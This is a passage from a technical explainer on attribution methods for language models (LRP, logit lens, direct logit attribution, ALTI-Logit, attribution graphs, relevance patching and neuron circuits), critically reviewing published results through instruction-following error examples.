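Memory is usually the tighter limit, because a backward pass needs intermediate values from the forward pass. Gradient checkpointing stores only some of these values and recalculates the others when needed. According to Achtibat and colleagues, this requires a second forward pass but makes memory grow with the square root of the number of layers, so a model with four times as many layers needs about twice the memory. Prompt length can matter more than the number of layers. At 12,374 tokens, the average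 length of the GAIA2 prompts, each attention head's full table of weights has about 153 million entries and takes roughly 300 megabytes in a 16-bit format.

LXT's developers now recommend the gradient-based version for most users and keep the explicit one for studying the mathematics. They tested LXT 2.1 with version 4.52.4 of Hugging Face's Transformers library. LXT modifies that library's model code, so a later Transformers release could break LXT. Checkpointing in Transformers works only in training mode, which normally activates dropout, a technique that randomly sets some values to zero. LXT turns dropout off, and anyone writing a version by hand has to do the same, or the scores will vary from run to run. The sample code in LXT's *How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?* needs a correction because its SiLU function returns an undefined variable.

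Alternatives include LRPx, a compact toolbox by Arras and colleagues that computes both CP-LRP and AttnLRP, and the code Tan and colleagues published for their error analysis. Another package, autolrp, runs a model without changes to the model's code and includes an example of next-token attribution with GPT-2, but its contrastive example compares two classes in an image.

According to its package page, LXT is released under the BSD 3-Clause licence, but LRP is patented and free only for personal and scientific use. The standard BSD 3-Clause text has no such restriction, so a company would need to clarify the patent terms before building LRP into a product.

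## What token scores show that a single number from the residual stream does not

Producing a heat map of token scores requires a backward pass through the whole model. Studying the comma in the Japan itinerary takes less compute if we read the residual stream during the forward pass and reduce it to one number per layer or component. These numbers can show the layer at which the comma became the leading candidate, or which attention head promoted it, but not which words were responsible. The effects of two words can also cancel out within a single number if they are opposite.

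### Four common scalars

Write $\delta = w_{\text{tgt}} - w_{\text{con}}$ for the difference between the unembedding columns of the comma and " and". The logit lens applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to an intermediate vector, as if the model ended there. At the last position, the margin after layer $l$ is

$$m^{(l)} = \text{RMSNorm}\big(h_n^{(l)}\big) \cdot \delta.$$

The margin shows which of the two tokens the model would score higher if it skipped the remaining layers. After the last layer, the margin equals the logit difference.

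Direct logit attribution takes the output $o_c$ of one component at the last position, such as a head or an MLP block, and measures it along the same direction:

$$D(c) = \frac{\gamma \odot o_c}{r} \cdot \delta.$$

Here $r$ is the root mean square of the final vector, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. With $r$ held fixed, each value is the amount a component added directly to the logit difference, excluding its effects through later layers.

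Researchers can also project a hidden state onto a direction they choose, $p_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l)} \cdot d$. The vector $d$ might represent a property such as "the user has forbidden something", and the projection measures how strongly that property is present at one position and layer. A large projection doesn't prove that later layers use the property.

LRP provides a fourth number, the relevance summed over a hidden state:

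$$R_i^{(l)} = \sum_k R_{i,k}^{(l)}.$$

This is the share of the logit difference that passed through position $i$ at layer $l$. At the embeddings, it is the token score in the heat map. At higher layers, it is the score of a vector that mixes information from several tokens.

### Direct and total effects

Suppose a head in layer 10 copies information about the ban to "halls", and an MLP block in layer 20 uses this information to lower the comma's logit. The head's own output may have no component along $\delta$, so its direct logit attribution is zero. Removing the head would nevertheless make the comma more likely. The total effect of a component includes everything that later layers do with its output:

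$$T(c) = \Delta\ell - \Delta\ell_{\text{without } c}.$$

Relevance also follows the paths through later layers, but it estimates their effect from one backward pass instead of measuring it by removal.

A component's direct and total effects on a logit can be almost unrelated. In *Lexical Reference Frames*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured total effects in two open models, SmolLM3-3B and OLMo3-7B. They removed what a layer, an attention block or an MLP block had written at one position, ran the remaining layers and recorded the change in the predicted token's logit, relative to the average logit. Over 64 sequences, the correlation between these changes and direct logit attribution was 0.04 to 0.18, depending on the model and the type of component. Direct logit attribution can still measure the direct path correctly, but its ranking of components poorly predicts the effect of removing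 them. These results are for one token's logit, and the correlations for a contrast between two tokens might differ.

### Cancellation inside a component

Another limitation is that a single number doesn't show when one token counts against the target. In the example with tokens A and B, direct logit attribution gives the attention head only the total of +2.5, which is the sum of +3.0 from A and −0.5 from B.

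Now change B's contribution at full weight from −2 to −12. Its weight is still 0.25, so it contributes −3.0, which cancels A exactly:

| | Original example | B at −12 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution of the head | 2.5 | 0 |
| Contribution of A | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Contribution of B | −0.5 | −3.0 |
| Logit difference | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Effect of blocking attention to A | 4.5 | 12 |
| Effect of blocking attention to B | −1.5 | −4 |

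Both tokens matter a great deal, as the last two rows show, but the head now appears to have played no part in the choice. Measuring its total effect wouldn't help, because removing the whole head leaves the logit difference at 1.0. An ignored instruction could look like this if a head read both the ban on commas and an equally strong cue to use one.

CP-LRP gives A and B scores equal to their contributions, 3.0 and −3.0. AttnLRP gives them about 2.3 and −1.5, so their opposite signs are still visible, although all its scores add up to 2.65 instead of 1.0. In this extreme case, the head's relevance is zero, so an implementation that divides relevance explicitly passes nothing back. The gradient-based version still recovers the two contributions.

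### ALTI-Logit: between component and token scores

Splitting a head's output by position needs no backward pass. With attention weights and normalisation divisors held constant, as in CP-LRP, the output of an attention block is a sum with one vector $T_j^{(l)}$ for each position $j$ that the block read from. Leaving out the final normalisation, position $j$ adds

$$D_j^{(l)} = T_j^{(l)} \cdot \delta$$

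to the logit difference.

In a model with many layers, the vector at position $j$ no longer represents token $j$ alone. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, proposed ALTI-Logit to trace these contributions back to the input. The method treats each hidden state as a mixture of the states one layer below, with coefficients that add up to one. Multiplying the coefficient matrices, $M^{(l)} = C^{(l)} \cdots C^{(1)}$, gives the proportion of every input token in every hidden state. The score of input token $s$ is then

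$$S(x_s) = \sum_l \sum_j D_j^{(l)} M_{js}^{(l-1)}.$$

In an illustration from the paper, two hidden states add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first state and a quarter of the second, so its score is $10 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + 4 \cdot \tfrac{1}{4} = 6$. A simpler variant, called Logit, ignores this mixing of tokens and assigns each position's full contribution to the token at that position.

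The proportions in $M$ are the same whichever two tokens the user compares. If "upon" makes up half of a vector, it receives half of that vector's contribution, even if the entries that favoured the target came entirely from another word. LRP divides each entry's contribution separately, so it can give opposite signs to two words mixed into the same hidden state.

ALTI-Logit also stops at the MLP blocks. As Arras and colleagues summarise it, the token scores and the undivided MLP contributions at the last position together add up to the explained quantity, apart from biases:

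$$\Delta\ell = \sum_s S(x_s) + \sum_l D\big(\text{MLP}^{(l)}\big).$$

Ferrando and colleagues split each MLP contribution among the block's neurons. In GPT-2 Small, they found one neuron that pushes the prediction towards singular nouns after "this" or "that", such as "movie" over "movies" after "William described this", and another that pushes it towards plural nouns after "these" or "those". Each neuron seems to respond to the word before the noun, but ALTI-Logit doesn't add the neuron's effect to that word's score. LRP would pass the neuron's relevance back through the MLP block.

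The evaluation used the contrastive test of Yin and Neubig, in which a good explanation ranks the grammatically deciding word highly, and added longer sentences. One added task asks the model to finish sentences such as "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", where the answer is "Evelyn". These are some of the mean reciprocal ranks for GPT-2 Small:

| Deciding word | Mean distance in tokens | Random | Erasure | Gradient norm | Logit | ALTI-Logit |
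|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the recipient | 14.9 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subject of a distant verb | 16.4 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Subject, with a distracting noun | 3.9 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| "this", "these" and similar words | 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| "even" | 3.2 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

ALTI-Logit did especially well where the deciding word was far away or had a competitor. Tracing the mixture back lowered the score when the deciding word came immediately before the prediction. On sentences with "even", ALTI-Logit ranked the deciding word lower than random scores did, although in the larger GPT-2 XL it did better than random, with 0.71 against 0.59. On average, the paper's two methods aligned better with the linguistic evidence than the gradient and erasure methods did, but not on every kind of sentence,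 although the paper concludes that they do so consistently. The comparison did not include LRP.

Ferrando and colleagues compared sentences GPT-2 XL got right with those it got wrong. The contributions of the deciding words differed between the two groups, and they suggest that failure becomes much more likely when this contribution is small. This is partly a matter of arithmetic, because the contributions are parts of the logit difference between the right and the wrong word. That difference is negative whenever the model errs, so at least some of its parts should be lower.

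ALTI-Logit takes more engineering than the gradient-based form of LRP. According to Arras and colleagues, the official implementation requires a second, custom forward pass that uses stored attention matrices and weights. They extended it to Llama models but not to BERT, because BERT's normalisation layers are in a different place and the method would have needed a substantial redesign.

### How relevance gathers at the last position

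LRP can also give a single number, the sum of relevance over a hidden state. Tan and colleagues computed this sum at the last position for 57 errors by Qwen3-0.6B (21 from IFEval, 19 from the coding benchmark EvalPlus and 17 from MATH). Each error has 29 values, one for the embedding and one for each layer. On average, the relevance of the last position rose from 0.66 at the embedding to 18.85 after the final layer. Tan and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model progressively amplifies the logit difference.

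The rise doesn't support that reading. Only the last position feeds the output, so after the final layer it must hold all the relevance. Under conservation, its relevance at any earlier layer is

$$R_n^{(l)} = \Delta\ell - \sum_{i<n} R_i^{(l)}.$$

The profile therefore rises to $\Delta\ell$ whenever relevance at the other positions initially sums to a positive number. In the original example with A and B, the last position has a CP-LRP relevance of 1.0 before the attention head, with the other 2.5 at A and B, and 3.5 after it. The explained quantity is 3.5 at both points, so the rise is not amplification.

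Real amplification might not show up in the profile. If an MLP block at "halls" doubled the comma's lead over " and", the logit-lens margin would double, but the profile would stay flat at that layer, apart from biases, because MLP blocks keep relevance within a position. The profile does show how early the last position had collected the information that the choice depended on. Tan and colleagues write in the same appendix that the profiles increase "by construction".

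The shape of the profile could still be informative. For the 23 errors that the input heat maps had not explained, the paper rescaled the profiles and sorted them into three groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It also split the last position's relevance at each layer into a part from the first token, a part from the other context tokens and a remainder, which it calls self bias. The two ratios below divide the self part and the first-token part by the sum of the self and context parts:

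| Shape of the profile | Errors | Self ratio | First-token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly steady growth | 13 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Early plateau, late rise | 3 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Fast early growth | 7 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

Clustering the errors by where the relevance came from produced groups unrelated to the three curve shapes. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for two identical groupings and about 0 for chance-level agreement, was −0.004. Two errors with the same curve shape can have different sources, so one cannot tell from the curve alone whether the first token or the user's instructions dominated. The paper claims that shape and source are largely independent, but 23 cases are too few to establish this. The group of three has a lower self ratio than the others, but it is too small to support a conclusion either way.

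Averages over layers looked more regular. The self ratio was about 0.73 in the first third of the network and about 0.5 afterwards. The context tokens' share peaked at about 0.51 in the middle layers, while the first-token ratio grew from 0.15 in the early layers to between 0.27 and 0.36 in the late ones. Tan and colleagues interpret this to mean that early layers establish a bias, middle layers integrate context and late layers amplify the bias.

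"Bias" is a misleading name for the self part, which is whatever relevance remains after subtracting what arrived from other positions at that layer. If "halls" received the ban on commas in layer 10 and kept it in its residual stream, the ban's influence would count as "self" from layer 11 onwards. The paper also drops the weaker edges between hidden states before analysing the graphs, and any relevance they carried would end up in the self part.

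The paper also uses the three phases to explain why some errors show up in heat maps and others do not. The split covers only errors that do not show up, so it offers no comparison with those that do. The paper recommends intervening in the final six to eight layers because the parts change most there, but large absolute changes are expected in those layers because relevance at the last position is largest near the output. An intervention experiment could have tested this advice, but the paper doesn't report one.

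In a worked example on a number theory problem, the paper lists the three parts and their total, averaged over layers, for four sizes of Qwen3. The parts must add up to the total by definition, but for the 0.6B model they add up to 0.219 and the listed total is 0.693. For the 4B model, the sum is −0.069 and the total is 0.168. These have opposite signs, so a difference in scale can't explain the mismatch. Until someone resolves this, the split is weak evidence about how larger models correct errors.

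### Better readings of the stream

Three papers from 2026 improve on the logit lens. The logit lens measures every hidden state along $\delta$, a direction that has a defined meaning only at the output. An intermediate state affects the logits through the remaining layers, along a direction that changes with the context. Gu and colleagues found that halfway through OLMo3-7B, the logit-lens direction for a token was on average 75 degrees from the direction that raised the token's logit fastest.

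No other fixed direction would do much better. Let $\hat{b}_1, \dots, \hat{b}_N$ be the true directions for one token in $N$ contexts, each with length 1, and let $\bar{b}$ be their mean. For any fixed direction $u$ of length 1, the average cosine is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i u \cdot \hat{b}_i = u \cdot \bar{b} \le \lVert \bar{b} \rVert.$$

If the true directions vary widely, they largely cancel and $\bar{b}$ is short. For large $N$, its squared length approaches the average cosine between the directions from two different contexts. At mid-depth, the resulting limit was 0.30 for SmolLM3-3B and 0.35 for OLMo3-7B. The limit also applies to lenses that learn a separate linear map from data for each layer.

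Gu and colleagues instead pass the hidden state through the model's own remaining layers. Their method, LexFrame, controls how much information the state can still take from other positions. At order 0, the state takes none, because LexFrame replaces the attention output in each layer with a typical one estimated from ordinary text. At order 1, the state attends to earlier positions, but those positions have exchanged no information with each other since the layer under study. With no limit on the order, the reading is the model's output. At mid-depth, order 1 reached an average cosine of 0.97 in both models.

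LexFrame also estimates a component's effect by comparing the readings with and without the component's output. For order 1, these estimates had a correlation of 0.79 to 0.90 with the measured total effects, compared with 0.04 to 0.18 for direct logit attribution. High correlations are expected because the method and the measurement run the state through the same layers. The result for gradients is more relevant to LRP. Multiplying a component's output by the model's ordinary gradient gave correlations of 0.75 and 0.84 for attention blocks but only 0.63 and 0.71 for MLP blocks, because later layers respond to MLP outputs in a strongly non-linear way. These figures don't carry over to LRP, which changes the gradients, but LRP also has to summarise that response in a single backward pass.

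A second weakness of the logit lens is that a token's score combines all of the token's meanings. In He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, the example is "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a". The logit lens puts "bug" 20.37 above "insect" in Qwen3.5-2B. The margin doesn't show whether the software sense of "bug" is responsible. Sparse Readout Prism learns a set of feature directions $d_f$ from the unembedding matrix and writes each token's column as a combination of a few of them. If $\tilde{h}$ is the vector that the lens multiplies by the unembedding matrix, the margin becomes

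$$\tilde{h} \cdot \delta = \sum_f \beta_f\,(\tilde{h} \cdot d_f) + \epsilon,$$

where $\beta_f$ is the difference between the two tokens' coefficients for feature $f$ and $\epsilon$ is the part that the features miss. In the example the features add up to 20.43, with software defects in the lead, and the remainder is −0.06.

The features often leave a larger remainder. Across six models, they reproduced 72% to 81% of the tested logit differences with the right sign and an error below half the true value. A more important limitation for error analysis is that the features describe what the hidden state favours but not which words it came from. The method doesn't test "crash" or "programmer", the obvious sources here.

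He et al. also found that the output of a lens fitted to data can depend on the language of that data. They fitted the Jacobian lens, which averages the derivatives of the remaining layers over a collection of texts, once on English and once on Chinese. At one layer of Ministral-3-8B, the two versions gave different top tokens for every prompt, although the hidden states were identical. Two versions fitted on the same language disagreed on at most 10% of prompts. The plain logit lens avoids this dependence because it has no fitted part.

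Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, addresses a third weakness, that in middle layers the lens mostly returns words such as "not" and "more" for almost any input. The remedy is to subtract the hidden states of two similar prompts before applying the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$\Delta \text{logits}^{(l)} = \big(h_{\text{first}}^{(l)} - h_{\text{second}}^{(l)}\big)\, W_U.$$

In Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, subtracting "The cold dog was" from "The hot dog was" gives a result that contains food words such as "fried" and "crispy" from layer 8 on. The reverse difference contains words such as "grooming".

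This contrast is between two prompts, whereas $\Delta\ell$ is between two possible next tokens, and the two contrasts can be combined. A researcher could replace "commas" in the itinerary prompt with another forbidden item, subtract the hidden states at "halls" and measure the difference along $\delta$. That would show how the word "commas" changed the comma's margin at each layer. This tests the effect of an input word, but only of the one the researcher chose to change.

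Small mismatches between the prompts can spoil the reading. The first token's vector in Phi-2 is about twenty times as long as the others. When only one of the two "dog" prompts began with a capital letter, the best food word at layer 20 fell from rank 3 to rank 12. Tuomi also compared five networks that differed only in their random starting weights. All five made the same distinction, but their ten highest-ranked tokens overlapped by only 0.08 on average. A word's absence from the list is also weak evidence, because the list omits any difference that lines up with no token's direction. The published examples are the most illustrative of several hundred readings.

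### Where single numbers are the better tool

The main advantage of the simpler scalars is that they take less compute. One forward pass, plus one multiplication by $\delta$ per value, gives the logit-lens margin at all 28 layers of Qwen3-0.6B and the direct logit attribution of all its heads and MLP blocks. LexFrame takes more because order $n$ runs $n+1$ versions of the computation through the remaining layers.

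Scores for individual components can also show a conflict that a token score hides. In the sentences about Lee and Evelyn, Ferrando and colleagues looked at individual heads in layers 10 and 11 of GPT-2 Small. As earlier work on this task had found, some heads used the recipient's name to raise the logit of the correct answer, while others used it to lower that logit. A heat map combines these effects into one score for the name.

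Scalars that come with a direction are well suited to intervention, because a researcher can add that direction to a hidden state and watch the output. Gu and colleagues tried to make the second most likely token overtake the most likely one by changing a single hidden state. Averaged over layers, the logit-lens direction succeeded in 69% of cases in SmolLM3-3B and 81% in OLMo3-7B. It succeeded with little change to the other tokens' probabilities in 49% and 57% of cases, and the best direction calculated through the remaining layers raised these rates to 73% and 85%. Token scores don't provide a direction to add, but they can help a researcher choose which words of the prompt to change.

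## Tracing relevance between layers

A heat map shows how much relevance each token receives, but not how that relevance passed through the layers. Suppose "commas" scores −0.9 in the Japan itinerary. An attention head at "halls" may have attended directly to "commas" in layer 10. Or the full stop after the user's request may have picked up information about the ban in layer 5, and a head at "halls" may have attended to the full stop in layer 20. The score could be the same either way, because it sums the relevance from every route between the word and the prediction. Someone trying to fix the error needs to know the route, since stopping "halls" from attending to "commas" would block only the direct one.

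An attribution graph shows each route that relevance takes between layers separately. In Tan and colleagues' version, each node is the hidden state at one position after one layer, and each edge shows how much relevance passes between two states in successive layers.

### From nodes to edges

The backward pass that produces the heat map already gives every node's relevance, $R_j^{(l)} = h_j^{(l)} \cdot g_j^{(l)}$, where $g_j^{(l)}$ is the altered gradient at that hidden state. It doesn't give the relevance of each edge, because it sums everything a state receives from the layer above.

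To separate these amounts, Tan and colleagues store the gradients and treat each hidden state in turn as a new output to explain. The target for position $j$ is the inner product of the state and its stored gradient, which stays constant:

$$T_j = h_j^{(l+1)} \cdot \big[g_j^{(l+1)}\big]_{\text{constant}}.$$

Its value is simply the node's relevance. Propagating it one layer down and multiplying by the states there gives the edge from position $i$ to position $j$:

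$$A_{ji} = h_i^{(l)} \cdot \frac{\partial T_j}{\partial h_i^{(l)}},$$

where the derivative follows the same altered rules as before.

The edges leaving a state add up exactly to its relevance by the chain rule, $\sum_j A_{ji} = R_i^{(l)}$, but the edges arriving at it may not. In the example with tokens A and B, the last position has a relevance of 3.5 after the attention head, but its incoming AttnLRP edges add up to only 2.87 because the rest is lost in the softmax. A graph can therefore show where in the network relevance disappeared, while a heat map cannot.

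Each of the $n$ positions is a target, so the method needs $n$ backward passes for each pair of layers. Tan and colleagues reduce this number with a technique from earlier graph software. They make $B$ identical copies of the lower layer's states, run them forward, and start the backward pass from a different position in each copy, with zeros everywhere else. Each pass then gives the edges into $B$ positions, so $\lceil n/B \rceil$ passes cover all $n$.

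### What batching saves

These are the times that Tan and colleagues measured for Qwen3-0.6B on one A100 graphics processor, in seconds:

| Tokens | $B=1$ | $B=4$ | $B=8$ | $B=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 252 | 1.26 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 754 | 2.63 | 1.02 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 1,508 | 6.23 | 3.08 | 2.67 | 3.45 |

For the shortest prompt, a batch of 16 is 13 times as fast as single passes. For the longest, a batch of 8 is fastest, at 2.3 times the speed of single passes, and a batch of 16 is slower than a batch of 4.

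Tan and colleagues note that the gain fades but don't explain why. Batching probably saves only overhead, since halving the number of passes doubles the number of copies in each and leaves the total calculation the same. If every position is a target, a single pass takes about 4.1 milliseconds for both 63 and 1,508 tokens. This suggests that most of that time goes on starting operations on a largely idle processor, and that extra copies add little time until they fill it. With 1,508 tokens they soon fill it, and a pass takes about 14 milliseconds at a batch size of 8 and 36 at 16. Memory traffic may explain why the time more than doubles, since peak memory also doubles, from about 650 to 1,290 megabytes.

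The times per pass are so short that they probably cover one pair of layers, not all 28. If so, and if time grows with the square of the prompt length, an average GAIA2 prompt of 12,374 tokens would take about three minutes per pair and almost an hour and a half for the whole graph. The actual time should be lower, because Tan and colleagues skip nodes whose relevance is below 0.01 in absolute value. The heat map for the same prompt takes one backward pass.

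### Pruning

A full graph for 1,508 tokens would have over a million possible edges between each pair of layers, so it needs pruning before anyone can read it. Tan and colleagues sort the edges between two layers by absolute weight and keep the largest until they account for 85% of the total. The following invented edges all lead to "halls" in the next layer:

| From | Weight | Cumulative share |
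|---|---|---|
| "halls" | 5.0 | 50% |
| "response" | −3.0 | 80% |
| "In" | 1.0 | 90% |
| Ten other words | −0.1 each | 100% |

The absolute weights add up to 10.0, so the first three edges pass the 85% threshold and the other ten are pruned. Together, those ten edges opposed the comma as strongly as "In" supported it. Pruning them raises the signed total from 2.0 to 3.0, so the pruned graph overstates the support for the comma. Pruning is especially likely to remove the influence of a long instruction, because that influence may be spread over many words.

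A strong attention sink can make the rule prune much more. Suppose the first token also has an edge of 40 to its own next state. The total becomes 50 and the mark 42.5, which the sink and the 5.0 from "halls" together exceed. The edges from "response" and "In" are then pruned, although their weights haven't changed. The heat maps leave special tokens out of the colour scale, but the pruning rule, as Tan and colleagues define it, counts every edge.

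The last step keeps only the nodes from which a path leads to the final state at the last position. This removes fragments that no longer connect to the prediction, but it also means that pruning one edge can disconnect nodes in earlier layers. If "response" had received information about the ban from "commas" in an earlier layer, losing the edge from "response" to "halls" could disconnect "commas" too, however strong the edge between "commas" and "response" was. Each step keeps 85% of the weight, but losses along a route can compound. If pruning removed 15% of the relevance on a route at each of 28 steps, only about 1% would be left. The strongest routes lose far less, but diffuse ones can disappear completely.

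### The "First" error

Tan and colleagues take their main example of what a graph adds to a heat map from IFEval. The prompt is a request for two names for a new tonic, each in double angle brackets, "such as <<American Tonic>>", followed by an instruction to repeat the request word for word before answering. Qwen3-0.6B repeats the request correctly, but then writes "First" instead of opening the brackets for its answer. The logit difference is 5.25, which makes "First" about 190 times as likely as "<<".

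In the heat map, the word "First" in the prompt has a large positive score, while "<<" and "brackets" have strongly negative ones. Tan and colleagues consider this little help, because the evidence for the right token was also strong. The graph adds a sequence of events (they number the layers from 0):

- In the lower layers, the relevance at "First" and at "<<" grows at a similar rate.
- At layer 16, the relevance at "<<" jumps from 6.72 to 14.0 in absolute terms and overtakes "First". Tan and colleagues trace the jump to earlier words such as "brackets such as".
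- "First" then makes large contributions to the last position at layers 18, 20 and 23, and "<<" makes two, at layers 22 and 24. Those from "First" are larger in total.

A state's relevance can rise because information from several words has gathered there, as with the profiles of the last position, so the jump at layer 16 doesn't necessarily mean that the model strengthened its preference for the brackets. The final comparison also follows partly from the positive logit difference, which requires the contributions in favour of "First" to outweigh those against it somewhere. The graph adds the layers and positions where AttnLRP places these contributions.

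A simpler explanation, based on the prompt, is that the model kept copying past the end of the passage it had to repeat. The next sentence in the prompt is "First repeat the request above word for word", so continued copying would produce "First". The large positive score in the heat map fits this explanation, and the late contributions from "First" would then show where the copying took place.

Tan and colleagues report no intervention for this case, so the graph only describes how one set of rules divides 5.25. It doesn't establish that the model would have written "<<" without the contributions at layers 18, 20 and 23, because other layers might have supplied the same information. Blocking attention from the last position to "First" in those three layers, and then in three others for comparison, would test this directly. The copying explanation is even easier to test, by replacing "First"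 in the prompt with "Now" and checking whether the model writes "Now".

### Graphs of trained features

The label of a node such as "layer 16, position of <<" gives the node's place in the network but not the information its state contains. Researchers try to identify that information by building graphs with transcoders. A transcoder is a separately trained substitute for an MLP block. It predicts the block's output from its input using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once, and researchers hope that each feature represents a recognisable concept.

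*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the procedure for Gemma-3-4b-it, a model that takes images and text. After training the transcoders, the method holds the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the on-off state of each feature at their values for the given prompt. The substitute model is then linear around that input, and the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is a product of three parts:

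$$A_{s \to t} = f_s^\top J\, e_t.$$

Here $f_s$ is the vector that feature $s$ writes to the residual stream, $J$ describes how the fixed network carries it to the later layer and position, and $e_t$ is the direction that feature $t$ reads. Some transcoders write to several later layers, and for these *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) sums the product over all the layers involved. That study keeps the features that account for 80% of the effect on the final logit and the edges that account for 95% of the edge effect. This criterion keeps an edge that is small within its layer but important for the output, whereas Tan and colleagues' rule compares the edge only with its neighbours.

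Holding the attention weights constant has the same drawback as in CP-LRP, because no edge represents an influence on where a position attends. Every model also needs its own transcoders. Tan and colleagues add that such graphs usually work only for short prompts and take considerable expertise to read. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups related features automatically to reduce the manual work.

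A more basic problem is that the features don't reproduce the original model exactly, so the graph needs extra nodes for the errors. These errors can matter a lot. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, a related tool that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features. When they removed the residual stream's error nodes in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, performance on verb agreement collapsed.

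### Relevance patching

The main purpose of that work was to bring LRP closer to real interventions. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies one component's activation from the second run into the first, and measures the change in the output. This takes a separate run for each component. Relevance patching (RelP) estimates all the changes from two forward passes and one backward pass:

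$$\hat{c}(n) = \big(n(x_{\text{patch}}) - n(x_{\text{original}})\big) \cdot \rho_n.$$

The vector $n(x)$ is the component's activation on prompt $x$, and $\rho_n$ is the altered gradient from LRP. An older method, attribution patching, uses the ordinary gradient instead.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested how well both methods estimate changes in a logit difference, using 100 pairs of sentences like the one about Lee and Evelyn, with the names swapped in the second of each pair. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured changes was 0.006 for estimates from ordinary gradients and 0.956 for those from RelP. RelP also did better across the other seven models, although the gains for attention outputs were smaller.

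This is good evidence that the altered gradients can predict the effects of interventions, but it doesn't apply directly to the graphs of Tan and colleagues. RelP treats attention weights as constants, as CP-LRP does, and the test measured the effects of components, not of edges. The two methods also measure different things. If the patched activation is zero, the formula gives $-R_n$, so ordinary relevance corresponds to replacing a hidden state with zeros, which may be unlike any state the model normally produces. A paired prompt provides a more natural replacement. For the Japan itinerary, the paired prompt could forbid "colons" instead of "commas". For many real errors, though, there is no obvious pair, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues name as a limitation.

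### Circuits of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, dispense with trained features and apply RelP to the individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. If $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the values of two neurons, and $R_t = v_t\,G(v_t)$ is the relevance of the later one, the edge between them is

$$\text{Flow}_{s \to t} = \frac{v_s}{v_t} \frac{\partial v_t}{\partial v_s}\, R_t = v_s \frac{\partial v_t}{\partial v_s}\, G(v_t).$$

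This is Tan and colleagues' edge formula, with single neurons in place of whole hidden states. Because the two neurons may be many layers apart, the derivative can include paths through other neurons or be limited to the direct connection. Direct edges worked better, probably because each indirect path also appears in the graph as a chain of direct edges.

On verb agreement, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms, with every other neuron set to its average value. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of Pythia-70M's performance, but only about 100 trained features to explain most of it. The different models may explain some of the gap in neuron counts, but Arora and colleagues also point to where earlier work measured neurons. Measuring inside the MLP block, before its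 last matrix mixes the values, made their circuits about 100 times smaller than measuring at the block's output. The edges are still hard for people to interpret, because reaching 80% of the original behaviour took about 100,000 of them.

Their case study includes the kind of intervention that the "First" example lacks. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The method found 257 neurons with high relevance. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling five of the six groups changed the top answer, but scaling the "state" group did not, even though its neurons had high relevance and plausible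 descriptions. The successes are somewhat selective, because the researchers chose the neurons by hand and picked a suitable factor for each group.

The components with the highest relevance may also not be the most important ones. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) instead learn the scores by training. Each step picks a random $k$, keeps roughly the $k$ highest-scoring components, and replaces the rest with activations from a paired prompt. It then adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. On 12 combinations of model and task, this method outperformed all the gradient-based methods they tested, including AttnLRP. But training needs a collection of similar prompt pairs, so the method doesn't suit a single error such as "First".

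### A graph without gradients

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) object in *Every Component Is a Lookup* that LRP offers several sets of rules and no clear way to choose between them. Their method, UNPACK, builds a graph from one forward pass. It treats both attention heads and MLP blocks as operations that select from a set of stored values, and holds the strength of each selection constant. UNPACK divides the credit that reaches a head among the positions the head read from, in proportion to what each contributed. It then splits each position's credit equally among the query, the key and the value, and passes it on to the earlier components that produced them.

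Unlike AttnLRP, UNPACK doesn't differentiate the softmax, so a head that concentrates on one token can still pass credit to its query and key. The equal thirds are a choice, like the halves in AttnLRP. Chen and colleagues also limit how far credit can grow when contributions nearly cancel, so credit isn't exactly conserved. They report stable results under other settings.

Labelling each edge as query, key or value makes the graph more specific than one between hidden states. Chen and colleagues checked this on GPT-2 Small with sentences in which one of two names occurs twice. Earlier interventions had shown that certain heads suppress the repeated name by changing the queries of the heads that copy a name to the output. UNPACK found these heads on the query side in every case, with a median rank of 1, but on the key side in only 48% of cases, with a median rank of 10. For the "First" error,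 such labels could distinguish a change in which tokens the last position attended to from a change in the information it received from them.

The same experiment shows that a strong edge can be misleading. Components in the first layer received high credit on every prompt, so Chen and colleagues compared the sentences with matched ones in which no name repeats. With the matched sentences, the components in layers 2 to 6 already known to matter appeared in the relevant part of the graph 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while other components dropped by at most 19 points. The first layer barely changed, which suggests that it acts like a bias and has little to do with the task. Identifying which edges are specific to the "First" error would require a similar control, such as a prompt where the answer follows the copied request without conflict. Chen and colleagues caution that some tasks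 have no suitable matched prompt.

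## Testing whether the scores are faithful

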